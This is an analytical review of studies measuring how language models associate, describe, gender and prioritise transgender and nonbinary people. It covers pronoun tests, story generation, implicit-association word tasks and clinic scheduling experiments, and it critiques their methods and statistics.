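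Hafner and colleagues worry about diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician attributes a physical symptom to a patient's mental health. Their results make this worth testing in medical software, but they don't show that it happens, because no prompt described a symptom or asked for a diagnosis.

### Larger models

Hafner and colleagues also report that larger models associate gender with sex more strongly. They gave each model a score that rises when the conventional ending is more likely than the alternatives. Scores ranged from 0.42 for the smallest T5 to 3.22 for Mixtral. The rank correlation between score and model size was 0.89, where 1 would mean that every larger model scored higher.

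The trouble is that the alternatives include the five identity words, so the score also rises when those words are merely rare. Take a model that has learned nothing about testosterone and gives "a man" and "a woman" 0.006 each after every prompt, and the five identity words 0.00019 each. The conventional ending beats the average of the six alternatives by about 2.9 in logarithms, not far from Mixtral's score. (The published formula divides the total only by the number of gender words. That would give scores far larger than the published ones, so the team must have averaged further.)

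A cleaner measure in the same study compares the same ending after matched prompts, such as "a man" after testosterone and after estrogen, so the ending's rarity doesn't affect the result. By this measure too, larger models more consistently linked "a man" to the male characteristics. The claim about size therefore probably holds for "a man", although the figure of 0.89 may overstate it. The five identity words did not lean consistently either way in the larger models.

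*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested how masked language models, the type RoBERTa belongs to, link personality traits to gender. It found that larger models had more bias between men and women but less bias involving neopronouns.

### From pretrained models to chatbots

All 16 models that Hafner and colleagues tested are pretrained models, which simply continue a text. Developers train chatbots further, usually by fine-tuning them first on example answers and then on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Hafner writes that such fixes "remain surface-level", but the study can't show this because it didn't test any chatbots.

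*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after the extra training. Each model continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier labeled whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows the share of negative portrayals for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities minus the share for binary ones, in percentage points.

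| Model | Pretrained | After preferred answers only | After example answers, then preferred ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

After both stages of training, the usual way to make a chatbot, the gap was larger in three of the four models and unchanged in the other. Training on preferred answers alone clearly narrowed it in the two Pythia models. This kind of classifier may rate a sympathetic story as negative if, for example, someone loses a job after coming out, so some of the increase could come from models writing more about hardship. Still, training a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't guarantee that the gap will shrink.

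These models are small and trained on public data, while the companies behind current chatbots use far more data and more elaborate methods. The results make it plausible that the associations persist in today's systems, but they don't show how strong the associations are. Word-association tests on chat models give more direct evidence. Outsiders generally can't repeat the testosterone test on a closed chatbot, because it requires the probability of every possible ending. They could repeat it on recent models with downloadable weights, many of which come in both a pretrained and a chat version, and compare the two to see what the extra training changed.

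## What models write about people

A pretrained model's associations matter to most people only if they show up in the text it writes. Researchers have looked for them there in two ways. Some add a word such as "transgender" to a prompt and compare the output with what the model writes without it. Others check whether the model keeps the pronouns in its prompt, and what it does when the prompt has none.

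### Finishing a sentence about a neighbour

Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026), in *QueerGen*, asked 14 models to finish 3,100 sentences with one word each. They combined ten ordinary nouns ("neighbor", "cousin", "employee") with ten openings ("The neighbor dreams of being a") to make 100 sentences with no identity terms. Then they added each of 30 identity terms to every sentence. Twenty are queer terms, half for gender identities ("nonbinary") and half for sexual or romantic orientations ("bisexual"). Nearly all of the other ten describe a majority ("cisgender", "heterosexual"). These ten are the control, since a model may react to any mention of gender or sexuality.

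The team scored the completions for sentiment, regard, toxicity and diversity. For sentiment, they ran VADER, the word-list program that Caraballo also tried on newspaper articles, on the added word alone. A second program estimated regard, meaning how much respect a sentence shows the person in it, and Perspective scored toxicity. The team hid the identity term from both the regard program and Perspective. They measured diversity as the number of different words in 100 completions.

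The oldest models, BERT and RoBERTa, did worst, and their completions for queer subjects generally had the lowest sentiment, the highest toxicity and the most negative regard. The smaller RoBERTa model most often used "doctor" for unmarked people and "threat" for queer ones. The larger BERT model most often used "teacher" for unmarked people and "prostitute" for both marked groups, so its output seems to have been affected by gender and sexuality in general. Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 showed smaller and less consistent differences between groups.

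The four closed models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, tended to write more toxic completions for unmarked people. Sosto and colleagues conclude that such models redistribute bias and sometimes shift harm onto unmarked subjects. Their own significance tests support this for only two of the four:

| Model | Toxicity, p | Negative regard, p | Group with the most negative regard |
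|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.012 | under 0.001 | Marked, not queer |
| GPT-4o | 0.595 | under 0.001 | Queer |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.585 | 0.094 | Marked, not queer |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | Queer |

(Here p is the probability of differences this large between the three groups if the model really treated them alike. Researchers usually call anything under 0.05 significant.)

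GPT-4o's toxicity result may well be due to chance, and its regard scores show the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash has significant differences between groups on both measures, but a different group has the worst score on each.

"Harm" is also a strong word for the completions about unmarked people. DeepSeek R1 finished "The individual often behaves like a" with "fool", which is rude but insults no group. Unmarked people also don't stand in for cisgender people, who have their own sentences in the test. Newer models may simply write loosely about people in general and carefully about anyone with an identity label. The most frequent completions fit this reading. In five of the ten newer models, the most common word for queer subjects was "person", which is inoffensive but unspecific. None of the 14 models had "person" as its most common word for either other group, and the newer models mostly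 gave those groups jobs, such as "teacher" or "consultant".

The average scores are not very reliable. VADER gave a score other than zero to only about 7% of the completions, and each model wrote 100 completions about unmarked people, so the average sentiment for unmarked people depends on roughly seven words per model. The regard program also gives odd ratings. When DeepSeek R1 finished "The genderqueer individual often behaves like a" with "androgynous", the program rated the sentence 95% negative.

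### Gender identity apart from sexuality

Most of the QueerGen averages combine gender identity with sexuality, but Sosto and colleagues also scored each term separately. Terms containing "gender", such as "agender" and "genderfluid", consistently drew negative words, except for "transgender man" and "transgender woman", which more often drew neutral ones. Terms containing "sexual" had high scores for attacks on identity and relatively negative regard.

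These patterns partly follow the wording rather than the group. "Gender conforming" also drew negative words, and "heterosexual" was among the terms with high attack scores, though neither describes a minority. Terms for women, whether transgender or cisgender, drew more toxic completions than the matching terms for men.

Sosto and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training suppresses harmful text containing "trans" and protects the rarer gender terms less. An older study, *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023), makes that explanation less convincing. It had three early models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT) continue sentences such as "Cypress is genderfluid and". Perspective rated 16% of the continuations toxic after "genderfluid", 11% after "genderqueer", 4% after "woman", 3% after "transgender" or "nonbinary", and 0.5% after "man". These models had no safety training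 of that kind, yet their continuations were still rated toxic less often after "transgender" than after "genderfluid". Rarity doesn't explain everything either, since "agender" is also rare and only 2% of its continuations were rated toxic.

In the same study, about 99% of the models' references to genitals followed prompts that included a transgender or nonbinary identity, far more than those identities' share of the prompts. A toxicity score can miss this pattern. None of the prompts had mentioned genitals. Transgender people often get such remarks from strangers, and Ovalle and colleagues argue that the models reproduce this behavior.

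### Characters who talk about their pronouns

*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) examines what whole conversations are about, which a single word can't show. In the study, models act out short scenes with a friend, doctor, landlord, boss or professor. In one scene, the model plays a transgender woman whose friend asks about her holiday plans. Other versions call the character "a woman" or "a cisgender woman". Nothing else in the prompts brings up gender or sexuality. The study collected about 93,000 replies from each of four models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3.5, a 2026 model added in a revision.

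A simple word-counting program was trained to identify which group of characters each reply came from after the identity terms had been deleted. In the everyday chats written by Gemma 3, it correctly identified 94% of the replies by queer characters, 83% of those by characters marked as cisgender or straight, and 76% of those by unmarked characters. Replies by queer characters were the easiest to identify in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting.

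Part of that gap may be an artefact of unequal group sizes. Twenty of the 32 identity phrases in the prompts are queer, and Ghosal and colleagues don't mention balancing the groups. A classifier of this kind tends to pick the largest group in unclear cases, which raises its recall for that group and lowers it for the others.

For queer characters, the words it relied on included "pronouns", "misgendered", "hormone", "transition" and "discrimination". In two of the models, "pronouns" was among the most telling words in four of the five settings, including conversations with a landlord. Words such as "leak", "rats" and "mold" distinguished Gemma's unmarked tenants. A second analysis, which grouped the replies by topic, also found significant differences between queer characters and both other groups in every setting.

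Twelve of the 20 queer phrases describe gender identity and the rest describe sexuality or just say "queer", but the published results combine the two groups. The vocabulary partly separates them, since talk of misgendering, hormones and transition must come mostly from the transgender and nonbinary characters. The main worked example is about sexuality. When asked about the holidays, Gemma's gay man complains that an aunt called his boyfriend "just a friend", while its cisgender man plans a small family gathering.

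In the medical scenes, queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health or transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", the experience of going to a doctor with an unrelated problem and getting questions about one's gender. The comparison is only partly fair, because many of these prompts give no reason for the visit and the model has to invent one, whereas the doctor disregards the reason the patient gave.

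The team also checked whether people notice the difference. Three LGBTQ+ annotators read each of 204 chats from Gemma and 204 from Llama 3.3, with the identity terms removed, and guessed whether the speaker was queer. If they guessed at random, all three would say "queer" for about one chat in eight, so a much higher rate means that some chats contain clues. A statistical model estimated from the votes that 38% of queer characters' chats from Gemma and 74% from Llama contained such clues. Counting "undecided" votes the other way changes the estimates only slightly, to 37% and 70%.

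Some of those clues are harmless. A gay man who mentions his husband is telling a friend about his family, much as a straight man does when he mentions his wife. In a chat about work or holidays, no equally routine remark would reveal that a character is transgender, so a separate estimate for transgender characters would be more informative.

### Whether the focus on identity is a mistake

A writer given only the prompt "a transgender woman tells a friend about her holiday plans" might reasonably assume that "transgender" is there for a reason, as it usually is in a model's training text. On this view, a model that builds the scene around the woman's being transgender has interpreted the request correctly.

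The cisgender and straight characters test this argument. "A cis man" also contains an extra detail, and "cis" rarely appears outside discussions of gender, so it should be just as likely to lead the models to write about gender. They mostly wrote about the holidays instead. Relevance therefore explains some of the focus on identity, but it can't explain why the models focus on it so much more when a character is trans than when a character is cis.

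Ghosal and colleagues accept differences between stories where they match documented differences in people's lives, such as higher rates of discrimination at work. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody has measured how often transgender people bring up being transgender when a friend asks about their holidays. The figure is probably well below 74%, though it is above zero.

The recommendation letters came closest to equal treatment, with many topics common to all three groups. These letters have a fixed purpose and a familiar form, so the model has less to invent. This suggests the default is strongest when the prompt says little else about the person, as is the case in many requests for stories.

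Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, asked 25 people, nine of them nonbinary or transgender, what they thought of such stories. In February 2024, the researchers had the free version of ChatGPT (3.5) write 160 stories about a man, a woman, a nonbinary person or just "a person" who was buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or having an unspecified experience. They then showed the participants a selection.

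The nonbinary characters often wanted to promote inclusion or express their true selves. One chose a car whose adaptability reflected "their fluid identity". Of the 40 stories about nonbinary characters, 13 included misgendering. Several nonbinary and transgender participants called the stories condescending or stereotyped, and one objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". Women made similar criticisms. Most of the men also noticed the heavy emphasis on identity, though two saw nothing wrong.

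Some apparent stereotypes are not specific to one group. ChatGPT used "resilience" or "resilient" 21 times for nonbinary characters, but also 27 times for women, 16 for men and 14 for "a person", so it was evidently one of the model's stock words. The misgendering and the symbolic car are better evidence of bias.

### Pronouns in 2023

Pronouns are easier to score than stories because a prompt can specify the right answer. Each item in *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) gives a person's pronouns and then a passage with a blank, such as "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" If Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem", the answer is "xem".

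Without worked examples, the models' average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns such as "xe". Scores for "they" varied widely. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 33.4%, while the first Llama scored 92.5%. Llama scored only 16.5% on neopronouns, although the prompt contained the answer. Hossain and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of these words in training text and to memorised links between names and pronouns.

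Ovalle and colleagues tested models on a task closer to ordinary writing. They gave the models an opening such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film" and let them continue freely. Human readers then judged whether the continuation kept using Casey's pronouns.

| Model | "He" or "she" | "They" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
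| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 96% | 95% | 74% |

OPT's 61% is misleading because the model often just repeated the prompt. ChatGPT's figures come from a separate check and may not be strictly comparable with the others, but the difference is large.

Two details help explain the early failures. All three older models kept using "they" more often after a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra" than after a name. In one model, the rate was 22% after names and 67% after descriptions. English speakers have long used "they" for a person they don't know, but "they" for a named individual is newer and rarer in print. The models also sometimes treated neopronouns as nouns. When they used "fae", which is also a word for fairies, as the subject of a sentence, they put "the" or "a" in front of it 43% of the time.

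### The 2025 re-test

In August 2025 Tang et al. repeated and extended the MISGENDERED test with five newer models. These are the scores without worked examples:

| Model | "He" | "She" | "They" | Eight sets of neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 95.3–98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 92.9–100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 64.9–85.4% |
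| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1–73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 1.2–70.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have essentially solved this task. Both do slightly better with "they" than with "he", so the old ranking no longer holds. The rise from 7.6% to about 97% on neopronouns overstates the progress, though, because the 2023 figure is an average over mostly small models. In a different test that year, ChatGPT already kept to neopronouns 74% of the time.

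Gender bias can't explain DeepSeek-V3's scores. The model filled in "he" correctly only 21% of the time, even though the prompt had just stated that the person uses "he", so it probably misunderstood the instructions or answered in the wrong format. With a few worked examples, its score for "they" rose to 99.7%, which suggests that the format was the problem, though Tang et al. suspect that its training data contained too little English.

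In a reversed version of the task, a model read a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and chose whether the person was most likely male, female or nonbinary. In many items the name and the pronoun suggested different genders. GPT-4o chose the expected answer at least 96.8% of the time for every combination of name and pronoun. When someone with a woman's name was called "he", Claude Sonnet 4 chose the expected answer only 41.7% of the time and Qwen2.5 52.8%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% when someone with a man's name was called "xe".

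Those lower scores have two possible meanings, which Tang et al. don't separate. The test counts both "female" and "nonbinary" as wrong for an Abigail whom the text calls "he". If Claude answered "female", it gave the name more weight than the pronoun. If it answered "nonbinary", it detected the conflict and made a defensible guess, because some nonbinary people use "he".

### Rewriting a longer text

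People more often ask a chatbot to summarise a message or improve an email than to fill in a missing pronoun, and *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of work. The Apple researchers paid 100 people to write 640 texts averaging 66 words. Each text is about one person, identified by a name, a job, a title such as "Mrs." or a family word such as "husband". The writers used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once as comedy.

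The team distinguishes two errors. *Gendering* means adding "he" or "she" where the original has no gendered pronoun, and *misgendering* means changing a gendered word so that it refers to a different gender. When the original said "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time, whatever the person's job or title. When it said "they" or used no pronoun, the models often gendered the person according to stereotypes, using "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. With neutral words such as "healthcare worker", they used "he" more often than "she".

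The texts that use "they" are hard to interpret because the word can be a person's chosen pronoun or a way to leave their gender unspecified. In one, the writer says of Mrs. Thompson that "they've been on top of everything", and GPT-4o changes this to "she has meticulously managed all details". If Mrs. Thompson uses "they", that is misgendering, but nothing in the text shows that she does, and "Mrs." suggests a woman. In another, "I called a roofer first. They came pretty quickly" became a story about "these guys". Here "they" almost certainly means that the writer didn't mention the roofer's gender or didn't know it. The writers used "they" because the researchers had assigned it, so the texts don't show which meaning is right. Adding "who uses they/them pronouns" to half of the texts would settle the question.

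Some errors came from assuming that a couple consists of a man and a woman. When a text described Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o referred to Eli as a woman. When someone announced that they were marrying Kelsey and couldn't wait to call her "my wife", Gemini described the speaker as "an honest man". These errors and a few other kinds, such as using "his" for a hunter whose gender was not stated, affected 2.2% of the results.

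The models also made some gendered texts neutral. They dropped "he" from texts about a male florist, a male hairdresser and a graphic designer. Kotek and colleagues found no case in which a model did this to someone who fit the stereotype for the job. They don't count it as misgendering, and the examples are few, but the change removes details that would surprise a reader who holds the stereotype.

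Since 2023, the best models have become very good at using pronouns that the prompt states, but they are much less good at leaving gender out when the text doesn't specify it. Nearly all the tests still involve only one person, although Kotek and colleagues noticed informally that models mix up people's genders when a text mentions several. *GRUFF* (2026), a German test, checks for this by inserting a sentence about a second person with different pronouns. In one example, a vet is "sie" (she) and a pet owner is "xier", a German neopronoun.

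### Guessing a gender and overriding one

Most nurses are women, so one can fairly argue that a model that writes "she" for a nurse is predicting well and isn't biased.

The objection has some merit when the text leaves gender open, but less than it seems to. Suppose that 88 of every 100 nurses are women (an invented figure) and a model rewrites 100 messages, each about a different nurse. If it always writes "she", it adds a false statement to 12 of them. Repeating "the nurse" or using "they" would avoid these errors. "She" is a good guess, but the task doesn't require one. Always choosing the most likely answer also makes every nurse in the rewritten messages a woman, when only 88% of them are.

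In fiction, an invented nurse has no true gender to get wrong, so the concern is the pattern across many stories. In the 40 ChatGPT stories about "a person", the character was "she" in 22 and "he" in 15, and the other three used no pronoun. One interview participant said that ChatGPT would never write a transgender character unless asked to, but 40 stories are too few to check this. If one adult in 100 is transgender (a round figure), an author whose characters matched the population would still write 40 stories without a transgender character about two thirds of the time. A complete absence would only become meaningful at around 300 stories. Even then, a story about buying a car may have no reason to mention that its character is transgender.

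Once the text states someone's gender or pronouns, the objection fails on its own terms. Take a man's name, James, and suppose that only one James in 200 uses "they". Suppose also that a text states "James's pronouns are they/them" for 99% of the Jameses who use "they", and by mistake for one in 100,000 of the others. The odds that this James uses "they" are then

$$\frac{0.005}{0.995}\times\frac{0.99}{0.00001}\approx 497$$

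to 1, or about 99.8%. (All of these numbers are invented, but the conclusion survives large changes to them.) A model that calls him "he" anyway has made a bad prediction, because it has relied on what is true of most Jameses and ignored the statement about this one.

Even someone who thinks pronouns should follow sex has a reason to object when a model changes them in a summary without noting the change, because readers can't tell from the summary which pronouns were in the original.

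Some of the people Gaba and colleagues interviewed proposed that chatbots ask a question when a request leaves something like this open. Asking makes more sense for a reference letter about a real student called Alex than for a story about a dragon or a detective. The person requesting the letter knows the answer and could end up signing a letter that contains a wrong guess, whereas a question before every story would quickly become tiresome.

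## Hidden associations and unequal decisions

A model can use someone's pronouns correctly and still treat that person differently when it has to choose between people. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether they would prioritise one patient over another because of gender identity. All seven answered no. But when the same models had to decide which of two patients to see first, most favoured the transgender patient in some clinics and the cisgender patient in others.

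These results are compatible because the prompts differ. A direct question about fairness resembles the examples that developers use to teach chatbots acceptable answers. A question like "Which of these two people goes first?" doesn't mention fairness, so the model probably relies more on patterns in its original training text, such as the link between gender identity and mental illness that Hafner and colleagues found in pretrained models.

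Psychologists draw a similar distinction between the views people state and the associations that show up when they sort words quickly, which many call implicit bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the sorting task for language models. On a standard bias test, GPT-4 had correctly chosen "not enough info" for 98% of the questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. But when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it gave all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative ones to "black". Across eight models, they found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, none of them about transgender people. They caution that the test records which words a model puts together and provides no evidence about a conscious or unconscious mind.

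### The word test

Hirsch and colleagues adapted this test to gender identity. They gave each model ten words at a time, five positive and five negative, and told it to label each one "cisgender" or "transgender". The words belonged to eight categories: emotions, morality, risk, veracity, appearance, knowledge, legality and crime, and life outcomes. Each model did 50 rounds per category, in English and Spanish. The team took the words from a list of prejudices they had compiled in consultation with transgender people, so the test measures known stereotypes.

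Let $N_t$ and $P_t$ be the numbers of negative and positive words that a model labels "transgender", and $N_c$ and $P_c$ the numbers that it labels "cisgender". The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N_t}{N_t+P_t} + \frac{P_c}{N_c+P_c} - 1$$

If a model assigns 30 negative and 20 positive words to "transgender", and 20 negative and 30 positive words to "cisgender", both fractions are 30/50, or 0.6, so the score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The score would be 0 if the model split the words evenly, and 1 if it gave every negative word to "transgender" and every positive word to "cisgender".

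The size of a score also depends on how often the model uses each label. If it writes "cisgender" after nine of the ten words in a round and "transgender" only after "ugliness", that round scores 1/1 + 5/9 − 1, or about 0.56, because of a single word. The direction of the scores is therefore more reliable than comparisons of their size across models.

Most scores were positive in both languages, which means the models tended to pair "transgender" with the negative words. The bias was strongest for appearance, risk and veracity.

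### Hostility or reports of harm

A positive score can come from text that isn't hostile. The risk category includes "suicide", "self-harm", "assault" and "harassment", which appear near "transgender" in a charity's report on hate crime as well as in writing that attacks transgender people. A model trained only on the charity's reports might associate those words with "transgender" too.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a harmless example of this kind of association. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people associate it with bad things because it often comes before words like "damage" and "illness".

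This explanation works much better for risk than for appearance or veracity. Reports of discrimination rarely describe the victims as "repulsive" or "counterfeit". The veracity category also contains positive words such as "authentic" and "genuineness". Supportive writing about transgender people often uses these words, so it should have lowered that score. The old stereotype of transgender people as deceivers is a likely cause. But articles that rebut the stereotype also repeat its vocabulary, so the scores don't measure how much of the training text was hostile.

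The models also couldn't answer "neither", even for words like "plagiarism" and "tidy". A control pair such as "deaf" and "hearing" would show whether models tend to assign negative words to the less common label whatever the subject. They don't always do so, since Bai and colleagues found that the models they tested leaned towards positive words for gay people.

### Who gets the appointment

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word associations were linked to its decisions. When its association score was higher by 1, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. If that held for gender identity, a score of 0.2 would raise the chance of a discriminatory decision from 50% to about 55%. The real link may be weaker, because the team put both tasks in the same prompt and wrote the decisions to match the words. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*,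 Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that associations also predicted medical decisions, but none of their 24 datasets dealt with gender identity.

Hirsch and colleagues directly tested how models make decisions about transgender people. They had GPT-4o invent 100 patients, half of them transgender, each with a name, an age, a sex recorded at birth and a gender identity. They drew 100 pairs of one transgender and one cisgender patient, and told the models to act as a clinic's scheduling agent and choose who goes first. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, because models often choose whichever option is listed first. Each model therefore made 200 decisions for each kind of appointment. A model choosing at random would usually pick the transgender patient between 86 and 114 times.

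| Appointment | Patient favoured | Effect of asking for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, STI testing | Transgender, by both OpenAI and both Gemini models | Little change |
| Mental-health crisis service | Transgender, by the same four models | Stronger preference |
| Gynaecology and breast care | Cisgender, by most models but not Grok 3 mini | Often a weaker preference |
| Prostate tests | Cisgender, by most models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite closer to even | Often a weaker preference |

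In the first two rows, transgender patients get the slot. Hirsch and colleagues object to this apparent advantage because it assumes that being transgender is itself a sign of infection or mental illness. It is also unfair to the cisgender patient, who may be just as ill.

### Reasons and symptoms

In half of the runs, the answer template required the models to give reasons before the name they chose, so writing the reasons could change the decision. For gynaecology and prostate appointments in English, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite moved noticeably closer to an even split when they gave reasons. Grok 3 still strongly preferred cisgender patients.

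For the crisis service, writing out reasons strengthened the preference for transgender patients. In the published examples, GPT-4o first noted that priority should depend on the severity of the crisis, then chose the transgender patient because transgender people "often face unique mental health challenges". That argument sounds considerate, so fairness training probably does little to discourage it. The argument that a patient is more typical is harder to defend in writing, though GPT-4o did use it to put a cisgender woman ahead of a transgender man at a gynaecology clinic. This explanation for the stronger preference is only a guess, and Hirsch and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

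Llama 3 ranked a transgender man lower for a transvaginal ultrasound partly because he might have had hormone therapy or surgery. This reason was medically wrong because hormones don't remove the need for screening. The prompt also didn't mention surgery. Hirsch and colleagues cite international guidelines that recommend offering cancer screening to transgender people who have the relevant organs.

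The team then repeated the experiment with symptoms added. A doctor had rated ten symptoms for each kind of appointment as high or low urgency, and both patients in a pair received symptoms of the same urgency. The preferences shrank but didn't disappear. The models evidently used clinical information when they had it, and a real scheduling system would normally have some, so the first version of the test probably overstates the bias patients would face in practice.

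### Having to choose

When the only information about two people is their names, ages, sexes and gender identities, the fair answer is to see whoever arrived first or toss a coin, but the prompt allowed neither. Hirsch and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that clinics do face ties, for example when someone cancels and two people want the slot.

A forced choice can also make a slight preference look large. Suppose a model gives the cisgender patient a probability of 51% in each of 200 pairs. If the software is set to always output the likelier name, the model will choose the cisgender patient all 200 times, but if it is set to pick names at random according to their probabilities, the model will do so only about 102 times, which looks like no preference at all.

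Bai and colleagues found less bias when GPT-4 assessed one person at a time. When they asked only whether a female student should study science, it said yes in 91% of cases, compared with 100% for humanities. Someone could check the appointment results the same way, by asking for each patient's urgency score separately and comparing the averages. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would be worth including.

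### Base rates and the person in the queue

Nearly all gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but this doesn't justify a model putting a cisgender woman ahead of a transgender man who is already in the same queue. In an invented example, a clinic has 990 cisgender women and 10 transgender men as patients, and a tenth of each group needs urgent care. Cisgender women make up 99 of the 100 urgent patients, but every patient has the same 10% chance of being urgent, whichever group they belong to. Favouring the cisgender woman confuses her group's share of urgent patients with her own chance of being urgent.

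If anything, the real figures might favour the transgender man. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 18% of LGBTQ people avoided care because they feared mistreatment. A patient who has delayed care may be more ill when he arrives.

The same reasoning applies to the crisis service. Transgender people have higher average rates of depression, which affects how many of them will need such a service but is little help in judging which of two people already waiting is in more danger. STI testing is different, because people come to find out whether they are infected, and a clinic could sensibly give priority to those at higher risk. Even then, the clinic would do better to ask people about their exposure than to infer it from their being transgender.

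A more serious complication is that Hirsch and colleagues don't say whether they matched the pairs on sex recorded at birth. If they didn't, some gynaecology pairs compare a cisgender woman with a transgender woman, and a model could reasonably choose the one with a uterus.

But anatomy can't explain the whole pattern. Suppose that 50% of the cisgender patients and 40% of the transgender patients have a uterus, and everyone else has a prostate. A scheduler that considers only anatomy, and picks at random when both patients or neither has the relevant organ, would choose the cisgender patient for 55% of gynaecology appointments and 45% of prostate tests. Whatever the percentages, any preference for cisgender patients in one specialty would come with an equal preference for transgender patients in the other. Most of the models favoured cisgender patients in both, so something else must have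 influenced their choices, most likely the words that mark a patient as transgender.

### Models that reason first

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help them detect stereotypes. Apsel and Jones ran Bai and colleagues' word test on 15 stereotypes with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the average bias score for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. For OpenAI, the score was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 without reasoning and 0.13 for o3 with it, but these are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Jia and colleagues also found no significant reduction when they compared DeepSeek's reasoning model with its standard one.

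Reasoning didn't reduce the associations of words like "cause" in the same way. Apsel and Jones therefore think reasoning interacts with social stereotypes in particular, perhaps because of how developers trained the models to handle them. They didn't test "transgender" and "cisgender", so it is unclear whether reasoning would also lower the scores that Hirsch and colleagues found.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, had five models sort names by a rule, such as "men go with career and women with family", and then by the reverse rule. Because the rule fixed the correct answer, Lee and Lai compared how many reasoning tokens the models used, much as the human version of the test measures reaction time. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more tokens when the rule went against the familiar pairing. Three other models showed the same tendency in most of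 the tests. In the tests on race and on men and women, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

Using extra tokens isn't a biased decision, and it doesn't necessarily indicate prejudice. All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones.

None of the study's ten tests covers gender identity. Three compare men with women, and the rest deal with race, age, illness, flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. The study makes it plausible that "transgender" and "cisgender" would produce similar differences, but confirming this would require a separate test.

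### Medical advice

Patients also ask language models about treatments, and doctors use them to suggest diagnoses. Chang and colleagues gave four models from 2024 38 medical prompts, 21 of which mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. About half of those 21 concerned transgender or nonbinary people. Medically trained reviewers judged 43% to 62% of the answers to those 21 prompts inappropriate, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 65% of the answers to the other 17.

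The models therefore did badly whether or not the prompt mentioned an identity, and no worse overall when it did. Refusals complicate the comparison slightly, because they didn't count as inappropriate. Claude 3 Haiku refused three of the 21 prompts that mentioned an identity and none of the others.

The mistakes were different, though. When a transgender man asked whether testosterone would make him infertile, Gemini 1.5 Flash warned that it would suppress his sperm production and suggested freezing sperm beforehand. This is a clear case of the cisnormative default, since the model treated him as a cisgender man even though the prompt identified him as transgender. Someone who followed the advice could miss the chance to freeze his eggs.

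In another case, Claude 3 Haiku listed borderline personality disorder first among the likely diagnoses for a transfeminine patient, but left it out when the note described a man. The reviewers thought a different disorder fitted the patient's symptoms better. They also noted that doctors overdiagnose borderline personality disorder in patients with traditionally feminine traits, so the model may have been reacting to femininity rather than transgender identity. A third version of the note, about a cisgender woman, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

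Some of these errors come from a general tendency to give too much weight to any detail in the prompt. For example, one healthy 19-year-old planned a career in cardiology, and GPT-4o recommended a heart test "especially given his interest in cardiology". Chang and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so another run might have produced different mistakes.

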